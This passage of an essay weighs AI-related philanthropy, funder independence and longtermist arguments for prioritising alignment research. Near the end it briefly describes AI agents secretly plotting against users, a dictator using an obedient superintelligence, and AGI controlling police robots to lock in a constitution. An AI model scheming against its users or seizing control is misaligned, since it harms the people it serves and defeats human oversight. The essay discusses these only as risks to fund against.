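Other donors are closer to the existing safety agenda. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced in July that it would give $100 million over five years to universities, think tanks and civil-society groups, to help protect power grids, hospitals and public information from attacks that use AI. Coefficient Giving, which advises the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, has committed up to $160 million to a new nonprofit for alignment research, according to Observer. That commitment is larger than both years of the People-First AI Fund combined.

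### AI that public institutions control

A grant helps an archive only a little if the archive has to spend it renting AI from a company whose prices and rules it can't influence. Supporters of "public AI" want to give public institutions the computers, data and models to run their own systems. Current AI pursues this aim internationally. Governments, foundations and companies launched the partnership at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with initial pledges of $400 million. On a much smaller scale, the MacArthur Foundation gave the Human Rights Data Analysis Group $500,000 to develop AI infrastructure for civil society.

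Suppose a county archive wants to make two centuries of handwritten court records searchable. If it uses a company's online model, the company could raise the price or withdraw the model halfway through. The archive could instead run an open-weight model on a public university's computers, which would let it keep using the same version and let outsiders check the transcriptions for errors. Humanity AI's open call gives priority to open models in projects that depend on AI, which should make such independence more common.

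Open models pose a safety risk because people can remove their safeguards. They also need computing capacity. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife have donated $108.3 million worth of it to universities and nonprofits. They bought it from CoreWeave, in which Nvidia is a major investor, according to Observer. A university that relies on such gifts may own its research but still lose access to the computers when the donor's priorities change. Public money would give it more security, provided the government keeps paying for electricity, staff and new chips after the launch.

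### Can a grantee criticise its donor?

Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition that monitors OpenAI, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the OpenAI Foundation might be "just a drawer on Sam Altman’s desk". He worries about both who runs it and what its money may do to the organisations that accept it.

A funder can influence a newspaper's coverage without contacting the editor. In a hypothetical case, a town newspaper gets $300,000 of its $1 million budget from the OpenAI Foundation, and one of its reporters learns that a data centre built for OpenAI may strain the town's water supply. The editor knows that without another grant she may have to dismiss a third of her staff, so she might ask the reporter to write about the school board first. Readers would not know that a story was missing, which makes this kind of influence hard to detect.

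The Foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI. If strict regulation reduced the company's value by a third, the Foundation's holdings would fall by about $55 billion. A watchdog that did its job well could therefore leave the Foundation that funded it with much less to give. The directors might accept that loss for the sake of the mission, but most of them also govern the company, which makes their position harder.

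In October 2026 OpenAI gave $5 million to help mathematicians examine results produced by AI. Antena 3's *OpenAI donează 5 milioane de dolari matematicienilor, după acuzații de plagiat* reports that a mathematicians' association had just accused the company of plagiarism over its work on a famous problem. OpenAI denies having seen the work it allegedly plagiarized. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted to repair relations, though the money could still pay for useful checks. The Simons Foundation, which supports mathematics, chooses who receives the money, so OpenAI cannot easily use it to reward friendly mathematicians.

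Political spending adds to the suspicion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the group is trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI says the couple gave the money privately. Their donation is half as large as a year's funding from the People-First AI Fund and may influence the law more than grants to 163 nonprofits, though it is not evidence that those nonprofits have kept quiet.

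Unrestricted grants partly protect a recipient's independence. A donor that pays only for a named project can refuse to pay for an investigation, whereas the newspaper in the example could spend its $300,000 on reporting about OpenAI. The Foundation's grants also let recipients use any company's AI or none. By contrast, Reuters' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* describes OpenAI's own programme as subsidised access to its tools, with training and support, so a water company that accepts the help becomes a user of OpenAI's products.

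But an editor who can spend this year's grant freely will still want another. A single five-year grant that cannot be renewed would give the editor less reason to please the donor. Most of the 2026 recipients are new to the People-First AI Fund, so previous grantees may already expect that loyalty to the fund will do little to win them another grant. They may also have to lay off the reporters they hired. The long-term grants the commission requested would help with staffing, as long as the donor committed the whole sum at the start.

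Another protection is to have someone other than the funder choose the projects. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by Britain's AI Security Institute, and said its money would not affect which projects were selected. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts the fund's total support at more than £27 million (about $34 million). OpenAI therefore supplied roughly a fifth, and the fund could probably survive without it. Researchers who receive grants may still hope for a job at OpenAI, and no selection process can prevent that.

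Pooling money protects grantees best when the donors have different interests. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers set up, reports in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that the fund has given more than $5 million to 11 projects, including work on detecting AI agents that secretly plot against their users. A researcher the Forum supports might feel free to criticise one company, but perhaps not to argue that all of them should stop.

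Reid Hoffman, an AI investor and a major donor to the Democratic Party, offers a more encouraging case. His $10 million competition to restore trust in American institutions gave $9 million to CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California, to extend a tool that uses AI to analyse legislators' votes and the donations they receive. Hoffman is therefore funding a tool that could draw attention to his own political gifts. If it treats those gifts like anyone else's, that will be good evidence of its independence.

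Researchers could measure whether grants from AI companies make journalists less critical. Nearly 3,000 organisations applied to the People-First AI Fund in 2025. If the Foundation released its application scores, researchers could compare newsrooms that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly missed one, counting the critical articles each published about OpenAI before and after the decision. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to worry that grants discourage criticism, but unfair to accuse any particular grantee of holding back.

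### Making the people harmed pay for protection

Even a fully independent grant could fund the wrong thing. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, a proposal from August 2026, raises the possible objection that talk of "resilience" shifts responsibility to the people who must live with the technology. Technology companies have used the word when promoting their charitable work and when opposing regulation.

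Some invented figures show when this matters. Suppose a company's voice-cloning software leads to $10 million in fraud losses a year. For $2 million, the company could check that people have agreed to have their voices copied, which would prevent $6 million of the losses. A foundation could pay $1 million for library classes that prevent $1.5 million. Both are worth doing, but after costs the check would leave society $4 million better off and the classes only $0.5 million. If the company bears none of the losses, it has no financial reason to introduce the check, and it could point to the classes as proof that someone is dealing with the problem.

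A levy of 50 cents on each dollar lost would change the company's decision. The check would reduce its levy by

0.5 × $6 million = $3 million,

which is more than the $2 million it costs. The levy on the remaining $4 million of losses would bring in $2 million, enough to pay for the classes as well. A flat tax on the company's revenue could raise the same amount for libraries, but the company would owe it with or without the check. The weakness of a levy on harm is that someone has to show which software the criminals used. Where nobody can, a flat tax may be the only practical choice.

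In the August proposal, Catherine Simons and her colleagues instead suggest measuring what companies themselves do for resilience. They adapt the framework that Gandhi and colleagues tried on Australia to ask whether a company's decisions make it easier or harder for society to cope. They focus on companies that sell or install AI agents, because these companies decide how much an agent may do without approval.

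If a company sold hospitals AI agents that order medicines, an assessor would judge vulnerability partly by how many hospitals depend on the product, since one fault could affect them all. Coping capacity would include monitoring that alerts a pharmacist at once and staff who help when something goes wrong. Adaptive capacity would include limits on dangerous uses, searches for faults before release, and honest reports that other hospitals could learn from. The company would get credit for helping its customers cope, but wider sales would count as a source of risk.

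Simons and colleagues tried their method on Microsoft's public documents. Relying on public documents makes the assessment easy to repeat, but a company might improve its result by publishing better documents without changing its products. An assessor with the legal powers of the Illinois auditors could check what the company actually does. The method would also need to give weight to harm that customers cannot prevent, or a company might score well for supplying excellent alarms with an unsafe product.

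Resilience is still worth paying for. A hospital needs backups even if the law eventually makes someone else pay for the attack, because its patients cannot wait for the court case. The objection is strongest when a company offers grants in place of a safeguard that only it can provide. It is weakest for threats such as an open-weight model that has already spread, because it may be impossible to withdraw.

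### Who should decide what the public needs?

When Humanity AI began, MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said that a handful of companies should not make such important decisions. The same objection could apply to a handful of foundations. Nobody elected them, and some of their money also came from technology, including fortunes made from eBay and Hewlett-Packard. Humanity AI wants communities to set the agenda, but the foundations chose the open call's three subjects and will choose which communities to fund.

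Philanthropists have less power than a regulator or a dominant AI company. A library can decline a grant, and a foundation cannot compel anyone to use its preferred technology. Their power becomes a more serious problem where public funding has disappeared and a foundation is the only source of money. The commission heard from communities that ordinary philanthropy had sometimes become a system of "reputation management", in which applicants learn to say what donors want to hear. It proposes that foundations publish their selection criteria and explain how public advice changed their decisions, which would at least let applicants see how a foundation had used its power.

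Funding this work through taxes would leave the choice to elected governments, but it would not guarantee independence. A newspaper that depended on a ministry might hesitate to report that the ministry's welfare software was wrongly cutting off families' benefits. If an AI tax provided much of the state's income, officials might also be reluctant to restrict the companies that paid it. An independent council could award the money for fixed periods, and ministers could be barred from dismissing its members over an unwelcome article.

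A newsroom that gets a tenth of its budget from each of ten funders can survive offending one of them. It is even safer if the ten include readers, a public council and foundations that disagree about AI, because ten foundations with the same view of AI could all lose interest in the same story.

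## Why do many longtermists put alignment first?

Many longtermists would decline to fund a newsroom even if nobody could question its independence. They believe that a donor can do far more good by reducing the risk of human extinction, and that alignment research is one of the best ways to do so. These beliefs are separate, since someone could agree that extinction would be uniquely bad and still think that courts or newspapers offer the best protection against it.

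### How much the future could contain

The argument about extinction has four premises:

1. The future may contain an enormous number of people with lives worth living.
2. It would be a great loss if those people never existed.
3. People alive today can change the probability that they will exist.
4. A small chance of preventing a loss deserves weight in proportion to its probability and the size of the loss.

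If all four are true, a tiny reduction in existential risk outweighs most of the other good that the same money could do.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the case roughly estimates how many people could live in the future. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. At ten billion lives per century, that leaves room for 10^17 people. Even if humanity has only a 0.1% chance of lasting that long, the expected number of future people is at least 10^14, or 100 trillion. An expected number is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by their probability.

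Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, added the people who might live elsewhere in space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still argues for putting safety before speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses very little of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He concludes that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for anyone who wants to maximise total well-being. In a 2013 paper he proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome",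 meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

Some people don't think it is a loss when possible people never come to exist. Bostrom considers a view on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist. Extinction would then be bad because it would take perhaps 40 years from each person now living. He compares this loss with poverty and disease, and calls it a very important concern but not an overriding one. On this view, alignment would have to compete with other good causes for priority.

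*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that what we do now could still matter in a million years, even though the effects of most good deeds seem to fade, because some conditions last once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. The paper's best-documented example of a way to prevent it is NASA's search for asteroids, which by 2012 had cost $71 million and found over 90% of the nearby ones at least a kilometre wide.

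For AI they have no such record, so they use guesses that they consider cautious. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1%, although the expert surveys they cite mostly suggest 1% to 10%. They also assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. The total risk would then fall by

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000, and each $100 would buy a reduction of one in a trillion. With 10^14 future people, that is worth 100 lives. Spending $100 on bednets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives, so AI safety comes out 4,000 times better. Greaves and MacAskill regard 10^14 as very low, and with their preferred figure of 10^24 the same $100 would be worth a trillion lives.

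By their guesses, the case for funding AI safety over bednets depends on counting future people. Lowering the risk from AI by one in 100,000 would save, on average, 80,000 of the eight billion people alive today, at $12,500 each, while bednets save a life for about $4,000. But if the risk from AI is 1%, the cost falls to $1,250 per life, and AI safety is the better choice even for a donor who cares only about people already alive.

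The last premise has troubled longtermists themselves. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, shows that the simplest theories behind his position lead to what he calls fanaticism, the view that even a tiny chance of an infinitely good outcome is better than any chance of a finitely good one. He finds this hard to accept but argues that rejecting it conflicts with other principles that seem obvious, and he offers no solution. The case for AI safety doesn't depend on infinite values or one-in-a-quadrillion chances of success, but someone who gives $100 to it will never find out whether the gift made a difference.

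### Why a vast future does not favour alignment

Alignment does not appear in any of the four premises. Maxipok is the rule that people should raise the probability of an OK outcome, but it does not specify how. A library that reduced existential risk more cheaply than a research laboratory would therefore have the better claim to priority.

The size of the future doesn't help anyone choose between them either. Suppose a programme costs c, removes a fraction f of a risk r, and would thereby protect N future people. Its value per dollar is

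N × r × f / c.

When a donor compares two programmes against extinction, the number of future people, N, doesn't affect which ranks higher, because it multiplies the value of both equally. The ranking would be the same even if N were a trillion times larger.

Greaves and MacAskill assess both AI safety and a $250 billion programme to strengthen healthcare systems around the world. They assume the healthcare programme would remove 1% of a one-in-22,000 risk that a pandemic causes extinction this century. They describe it as extremely broad and not designed with extinction in mind, yet it still does more good per dollar than bednets if there will be at least 10^18 future people. By their figures, AI safety does about 5,500 times more good per dollar than the healthcare programme. A factor of 22 comes from the larger risk they assign to AI, and the other factor of 250 comes entirely from the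 assumption that $1 billion is enough to remove the same share of that risk.

They say there is no hard quantitative evidence for that assumption. The assumption covers policy work as well as technical research, so it gives no reason to prefer engineers to regulators. One of the two dangers they discuss is that a dictator with an obedient superintelligence could use it to crush all opposition and then leave it in charge after his death. Alignment with the user's intentions would not prevent this, but courts and legislatures that kept anyone from gaining so much power might.

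Some longtermists have recently questioned maxipok itself. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* argues that the rule relies on the assumption that nearly all possible futures are either very good or catastrophic.

### Broad and targeted interventions

Beckstead distinguishes broad ways of shaping the far future from targeted ones. A broad approach relies on benefits that nobody can foresee in detail, such as whatever talented students will do with a better education. A targeted approach aims at something specific, such as stopping an asteroid. Many approaches fall in between, including teaching children to take good care of the future.

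The distinction between broad and narrow interventions combines two things that can vary independently. EA Forum's reference article *Broad vs. narrow interventions* separates the number of steps between an action and its result from the number of different paths to that result. Promoting peace could reduce existential risk in countless ways, each with many steps, while handing out bednets saves lives in one way and in a few steps.

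A grant to train auditors for the Illinois AI law is targeted, even though it works through institutions. It has many steps, because the auditors must learn the work, find faults and get a developer to correct them, but those steps follow one path to one purpose. Longtermist arguments against broad interventions therefore largely don't apply to it. They do apply to a grant that keeps a concert hall open, which is broad.

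Beckstead doesn't claim to know whether reducing existential risk is better than making smaller lasting improvements. He finds reducing existential risk especially attractive because it makes sense even for people who know little about the far future, and because markets, governments and charities have weak incentives to do it. He thinks the most promising ways to make smaller lasting improvements may be highly indirect, such as improving education, science and political systems. He also says nobody knows how far the effects of ordinary good works spread, or whether those wider effects are good.

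### What an altruist should have done in 1500

Supporters of broad work often appeal to history. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads about a device like the telephone and wants future people to have the best possible long-distance communication. Drafting telephone designs would be pointless, so this person would do better to become a teacher, or to resist political and religious threats to science, and leave the invention to people who know more.

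*Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (Tomasik, 2013) makes the same point about 1800. An altruist then knew no modern economics, biology or computer science and would almost certainly have picked the wrong specific problem, but might have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection and institutions that help people cooperate would be valuable. Tomasik thinks these may still be among the best things to support. The EA Forum article also quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who imagines an Englishman in 1500 so worried about the end of humanity that he spends his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse. His research would have been worthless, whereas ordinary work or scientific discovery would have added a little to the wealth and knowledge that later produced vaccines.

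The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave two answers in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, which the EA Forum article summarises. The first is that past centuries are a misleading guide, because most existential risk today comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century. In *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, a 2017 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord dates humanity's power to destroy itself to the arrival of nuclear weapons about 70 years earlier.

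This answer is good but incomplete. People who worked to prevent nuclear war in 1950 were addressing a real danger, and so are people who work on AI today. Tomasik's argument concerns guesses about what will matter beyond the next few decades, and he accepts that a correct guess about a specific problem would give a donor a lot of leverage.

But people can know which technology is dangerous without knowing which research will make it safe. When Tomasik asked people at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2008 what they were working on, they described mathematics, philosophy and cognitive science. He saw nothing that looked even ten times better than the work of good academics. He later concluded that the academics' work was more valuable than he had realised, and continued to recommend donations to the institute. The institute later moved from technical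 research to governance, which suggests that even specialists with an early start could not be sure which kind of targeted work would be most useful.

Ord's second answer is that broad interventions receive tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted ones, so people who disagree somewhat about the merits of each should still give to targeted work. That ratio is plausible because broad work includes education and science. If the world spent $100 million a year on targeted work, 20,000 times that would be $2 trillion, which is less than governments spend on education alone.

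### Singer and the museum wing

The philosopher Peter Singer argues against giving to museums without appealing to the far future. In *Good Charity, Bad Charity*, a 2013 article in the *New York Times*, he imagined a donor with $100,000 who could help pay for a new museum wing or protect people from trachoma, an infection that causes blindness. At $100 a person, the money would save 1,000 people from 15 years of blindness. The wing would cost $50 million and improve 50 million visits over its lifetime, so the donor, having paid for one five-hundredth of it, could take credit for improving 100,000 visits.

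To compare the two, Singer asks readers to imagine a demon who will blind one in every 1,000 people who enter the new wing. If you would stay out, you value avoiding one case of blindness more than 1,000 improved visits. The donor who pays for trachoma treatment gives up only 100 improved visits for each person saved from blindness, so the treatment does at least ten times as much good as the new wing. Even if treatment cost $500 a person, it would do at least twice as much.

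Singer counts only the pleasure of the visits. A museum's supporters could reply that it also preserves knowledge or brings a city together, but they would then have to say how much these benefits are worth, and his example suggests the benefits would need to be large. The argument doesn't show that alignment is a better cause, since a donor it convinces might give everything to eye clinics. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who wants an AI safety fund to pay for a museum, because the same money could prevent serious suffering with much more certainty.

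### What the next dollar adds

Ord's point about funding can be made more exact. Longtermists often assume that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending on a problem does the same amount of good. The first million dollars pays for the best projects, and later millions go to weaker ones. If S is current spending, the total good is I × T × ln S, and the value of one more dollar is the derivative of that,

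I × T / S.

Here I is importance, the good that solving the problem would do, and T is tractability, the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in spending would solve. If two problems are equally important and tractable but one already gets 100 times as much money, the next dollar does 100 times as much good when spent on the other.

Nobody publishes a complete figure for alignment spending. Greaves and MacAskill reported that the only major foundation with AI safety and policy as a key focus, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), spent less than $30 million on them in 2020. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025), a paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, put the foundation's funding for alignment-focused research at $336 million, apparently over several years. The foundation has since promised up to $160 million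 to a single nonprofit, and Britain's Alignment Project has about $34 million. A fair guess might be $200 million a year outside the AI companies, which do not disclose what they spend. At that level, the next dollar would do only 15% as much good as it did when the total was $30 million.

*Giving USA*, an annual estimate of American philanthropy, puts donations to arts, culture and the humanities at about $25 billion in 2024. Spending on institutions' work on AI is much smaller. Humanity AI plans to give an average of $100 million a year, the OpenAI Foundation's community fund gave $50 million in 2026, and the Hewlett Foundation's programme averages $20 million a year, for a total of $170 million.

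Spending on compute is the hardest to estimate, because it includes building data centres as well as tracking and securing chips. The table uses illustrative round numbers of $300 billion a year for building and $20 million for the kind of tracking and security research that a safety funder might support. The last column compares the value of the next dollar in each field with that of the next dollar for alignment, assuming all the fields are equally important and tractable.

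| Field | Spending a year | Value of the next dollar (alignment = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, outside AI companies | $200 million | 1 |
| Building data centres | $300 billion | 0.0007 |
| Research on tracking and securing chips | $20 million | 10 |
| American arts, culture and humanities | $25 billion | 0.008 |
| Institutions' work on AI | $170 million | 1.2 |
| AI Civics, which begins in libraries | $3 million | 67 |

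An extra dollar for the arts would do as much good as one for alignment only if the arts' importance for AI safety multiplied by their tractability were 125 times as high as alignment's. That seems unlikely, because most arts funding pays for things that have nothing to do with AI, such as concerts and exhibitions.

Institutions' work on AI comes out slightly more neglected than alignment, but the difference is too small to be meaningful. If AI companies spend another $800 million on alignment, the total is $1 billion, and the next dollar for institutions looks almost six times as good by this measure. If half of the $170 million only helps charities use AI, less money pays for protection and the field is even more neglected. Once the comparison excludes ordinary arts funding, neglectedness no longer gives a clear reason to put alignment first, so a longtermist has to argue that alignment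 is more important or more tractable.

### Where one field ends and another begins

The same arithmetic clearly overrates AI Civics. It makes the programme look 67 times as good as alignment, even if AI Civics spends its whole $3 million within a year, because the table wrongly gives a programme of public discussions the same importance as all alignment research. Anyone could make a favourite project look neglected by defining its field narrowly enough. If a field received no funding at all, the formula would give its first dollar infinite value.

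The remedy is to divide importance whenever one divides spending. Suppose a city's libraries spend $100 million a year, $1 million of it on classes about AI fraud. If the classes provided 1% of the libraries' total benefit to AI safety, the next dollar would do as much good in the classes as in the libraries generally. If they provided half of that benefit, it would do

0.5 / 0.01 = 50

times as much. Splitting the classes again, into those on Tuesdays and those on Thursdays, would halve both the spending and the benefit and leave the value of a dollar unchanged.

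A narrower field is therefore a better target only when its share of the benefit exceeds its share of the money. This is probably true of institutions' work on AI, since a reporter who investigates AI companies does far more for AI safety than a typical arts grant. It is also true within alignment, where some research is much more useful than the rest. It would be equally unfair to compare the best fraud class with average alignment research or the best alignment research with an average concert.

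If a donor gives the library a grant for classes, the library might also move its own $1 million from classes to story hours, so the donor would in effect be paying for more story hours without knowing it.

Logarithmic returns are an assumption. A new field may get better value from its second million than from its first, because people must write textbooks before they can train auditors, while an established field may run short of people, so that extra money mostly raises salaries. In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness crucial to their argument and say they are not sure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

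### Work that takes ten years to mature

Many longtermists also object that institutions take too long to build. If a programme to improve schools or restore trust in courts needs ten years to have an effect, and advanced AI arrives in five, the programme will have done nothing to prepare people for it.

The size of this discount depends on when someone expects advanced AI. Suppose the chance of its arrival is the same every year, and there is a 50% chance that it will arrive within m years. The probability that it has not arrived after t years is

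0.5^(t/m).

Forecasts made in 2026 give very different values of m. In July, about 1,900 forecasters on the website Metaculus had a median date of October 2032 for the first general AI system, six years from October 2026. A ten-year programme would then have a 31% chance of finishing in time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June, reports that experts using a demanding definition of general AI gave it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does. On their figures, the ten-year programme has about an 80% chance of finishing in time. The Institute has since suggested that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance of advanced AI within two years, the programme's chance is 3%.

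Alignment research also takes time. If a typical project needs three years, it has a 71% chance of finishing in time under the Metaculus date. Under that date, the ten-year programme loses a little more than half of its value relative to the research project. The programme loses about a seventh under the experts' dates and about nine-tenths under the two-year date.

These differences are smaller than one might expect, given how confidently people make the objection. Except on the shortest timelines, delay reduces the value of slow work much less than neglectedness reduces the value of the arts, where the factor was 125. A slow programme that was otherwise three times as good as alignment research would still be the better choice for someone who accepted the Metaculus date.

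The objection also applies to some institutions more than others. The *Wall Street Journal* got Google to confirm its model's breaches by asking about them, which did not require a ten-year programme. A one-year course for auditors would be ready sooner than most alignment research. But a museum that hoped to change how a generation of children thinks about power would have to wait years for them to grow up.

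The all-or-nothing assumption is too simple. A half-finished programme may still help, and institutions may matter most after advanced AI arrives, if people lose influence gradually rather than in a sudden takeover. But someone who fears an early takeover has a reason to ignore the later dates, because if most of the danger lies in the next five years, work that matures afterwards will come too late to reduce most of it.

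Short timelines also weaken the historical argument for broad work. The altruists of 1500 and 1800 failed because they were trying to predict events centuries ahead. Someone who expects advanced AI by 2032 only has to predict six years ahead, and can study systems that already exist.

### Critics who reject the calculation

Loi and his colleagues at AlgorithmWatch think longtermists are wrong to set priorities this way. They accept that future people matter and that AI carries long-term risks, but they argue that the longtermist method directs attention and money away from what AI is doing to people now, such as discrimination by automated systems and poor conditions for the workers who train AI.

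Longtermists don't need to assume that superintelligence is inevitable, though Loi and colleagues accuse them of doing so. In their view, this assumption shifts the debate from what kinds of AI people want and who should build them to how to align something that is coming anyway. This fairly describes some companies' statements. But Greaves and MacAskill's calculation requires only a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for a halt to the development of frontier AI aimed at superintelligence, which would make no sense if it thought superintelligence was inevitable.

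A more serious charge is false precision. AI scientists surveyed about the chance of a catastrophe can give only personal judgements about something that has never happened, and these are much less reliable than the known odds of a coin toss. Multiplying them by trillions of future lives can make a guess look like a measurement. Longtermists can reply that every funder acts on guesses, and that it is better to write them down where others can challenge them. Greaves and MacAskill also show that their conclusion holds when they cut the number of future people by a factor of ten billion, but this tests only their assumption about the size of the future. On their lowest estimate of future population, bednets do better if $1 billion reduces the risk from AI by less than one four-thousandth of what they assume, and Greaves and MacAskill have no data to rule this out.

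Loi and colleagues also say that the calculation only appears neutral, because it can count lives but has no place for dignity or justice. They say it therefore favours people who already think that enough small benefits can outweigh a violation of someone's rights. Heikkinen makes a related point in a working paper. Some moral views limit how far many people's smaller claims can add up to outweigh one person's serious claim, and Heikkinen argues that Greaves and MacAskill fail to show that such views pose no problem for their argument.

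Ord replies, in the interview with Wiblin, that many moral traditions condemn extinction. A follower of Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between generations, would think it disgraceful to be the generation that ended it. Someone who cares about virtue could call it reckless to gamble with a future of a billion years. These are good reasons to take extinction seriously, even without adding up the lives that would be lost. They do not support the stronger claim that slightly reducing the probability of extinction outweighs nearly everything else, because that claim depends on adding up those lives.

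There is also a political objection. Loi and colleagues argue that longtermism suits AI companies because the risk of extinction does not threaten their profits in the meantime, whereas rules against present harms might. Companies may well find it convenient to talk about the distant future. But some of the people most worried about extinction are calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which would cost companies far more than most rules on discrimination.

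In their strongest criticism, Loi and colleagues accept that existential risk matters but argue that longtermists have looked for it in too few places. Human rights violations could erode democracy, which could stop countries from cooperating and leave them unable to deal with a threat to everyone's survival. They consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as misaligned AI, and suspect that longtermists neglect it because shorter chains of events are easier to model. They acknowledge that it would take empirical research to establish how common and serious this bias is.

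A longtermist could reply that a chain with more links is usually less probable. That is true, but it doesn't settle the matter. If rights violations are already happening and each of the three later steps has a 10% chance of following from the one before, the probability of reaching the end is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%, which is what Greaves and MacAskill assumed for an AI catastrophe. A threat to survival would still have to arise while countries were unable to cooperate, so the risk of catastrophe by this route would be lower. To choose between the two, a funder would also need to know how far $1 billion spent on protecting rights would reduce that risk. Loi and colleagues offer no estimate, and Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI is a guess.

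## Can culture and institutions change the very long-run future?

Longtermists would value a grant to a court, a newspaper or a school much more highly if its effects lasted for thousands of years. But Hutchinson (2026) writes in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that the results of what people do tend to "wash out", often within years and especially over centuries. Preventing extinction looks like an exception because extinction is permanent, whereas a better school system may have no remaining effect by the year 3000.

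### How fast an effect fades

Tarsney (2020) quantifies this worry in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. In the model, someone tries to put the world into a better state, such as human survival, fair political institutions, or concern for more kinds of beings. After some later events, the attempt no longer makes a difference. For example, a war might destroy the institutions, or a later movement might have created them anyway.

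In the simpler of Tarsney's two models, humanity never settles other stars, and the value of the attempt is roughly

p × v / r,

where p is how much the attempt raises the probability that the world is in the better state when the far future begins, which he puts 1,000 years from now. The value of being in that state for a year is v, and r is the yearly rate of events that make the attempt irrelevant.

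Much depends on r, as an example with invented figures shows. If a political reform has a 1% chance of becoming irrelevant each year, its effect lasts 100 years on average and has a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000. If the annual chance for preventing extinction is one in a million, that effect lasts a million years on average. With p and v the same for both, preventing extinction is worth 10,000 times as much.

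However, preventing extinction once does not guarantee a long future. Hutchinson acknowledges that if humanity died out a few decades later, preventing the earlier extinction would have changed little. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on preventing extinction with giving $1 million to people in extreme poverty, which he values at 3,000 years of healthy life. With deliberately cautious figures, preventing extinction does more good in the simpler model only if r is below about one in 25 million. In his other model, people spread to other stars and the value at stake keeps growing, so r only has to be below about one in 5,500. When he also allows for small chances that the future is much larger or safer than he assumed, preventing extinction does far more good. But that result may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which worries him.

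His results also favour changes where both the better state and its alternative are very stable. An archive meets only half of this condition, because a burned archive is gone for good but one saved today could still burn down next century.

### Minimal and expansive longtermism

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) ask how much the usual longtermist argument supports. Minimal longtermism holds that philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers should put far more resources into preventing catastrophes from technologies such as AI and engineered viruses. Preventing such catastrophes may be the only good way to improve the far future. Minimal longtermism may matter in only a few decisions, and might require less than 2% of the world's income.

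Expansive longtermism is the view that there are many ways to improve the far future, and that effects on it largely determine the best option in nearly every decision. On this view, that would remain true even if the world already spent more than half its income on the far future. A museum director who accepts the minimal view can choose next year's exhibition without thinking about the next million years, whereas on the expansive view those years would probably be the main consideration.

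Greaves and Tarsney argue that the usual case establishes only the minimal view, though the expansive one may be true. They are very uncertain about attempts to permanently improve values or institutions, because talented people have tried for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions, and there is no clear mechanism that would make their successes last.

Greaves and Tarsney do see indirect ways to affect the far future. Better education could lead voters to demand sensible pandemic policies, and cultural exchange between great powers could make their citizens more averse to war. If an orchestra's tour of a rival country made nuclear war slightly less likely, it could affect the far future even if everyone forgot the music. But they warn that governments and foundations already pursue many such goals, so extra money may achieve little.

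### How advanced AI could make values last

Many people now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that AGI could preserve detailed values, and run institutions that pursue them, for millions and plausibly trillions of years. By lock-in they mean that some feature of the long-term future goes from quite uncertain to much less so. The world can still change afterwards, but within a narrower range.

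Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a government that dominates the world might use AGI to preserve a constitution. The government would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, give it control over military and police robots, and keep copies of it in several places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. As the AGI learns, its successors might start to interpret the constitution differently, so the government would reload the original AGI to check them. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant.

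Other changes could remove the usual reasons regimes end. Every dictator so far has died or will die, but a ruler who could copy his mind into a computer might stay in power indefinitely. Parents cannot fully choose their children's values, but a government could design AI citizens who agree with it, so it would not need to spy on them. Once scientists had discovered nearly everything, new inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power.

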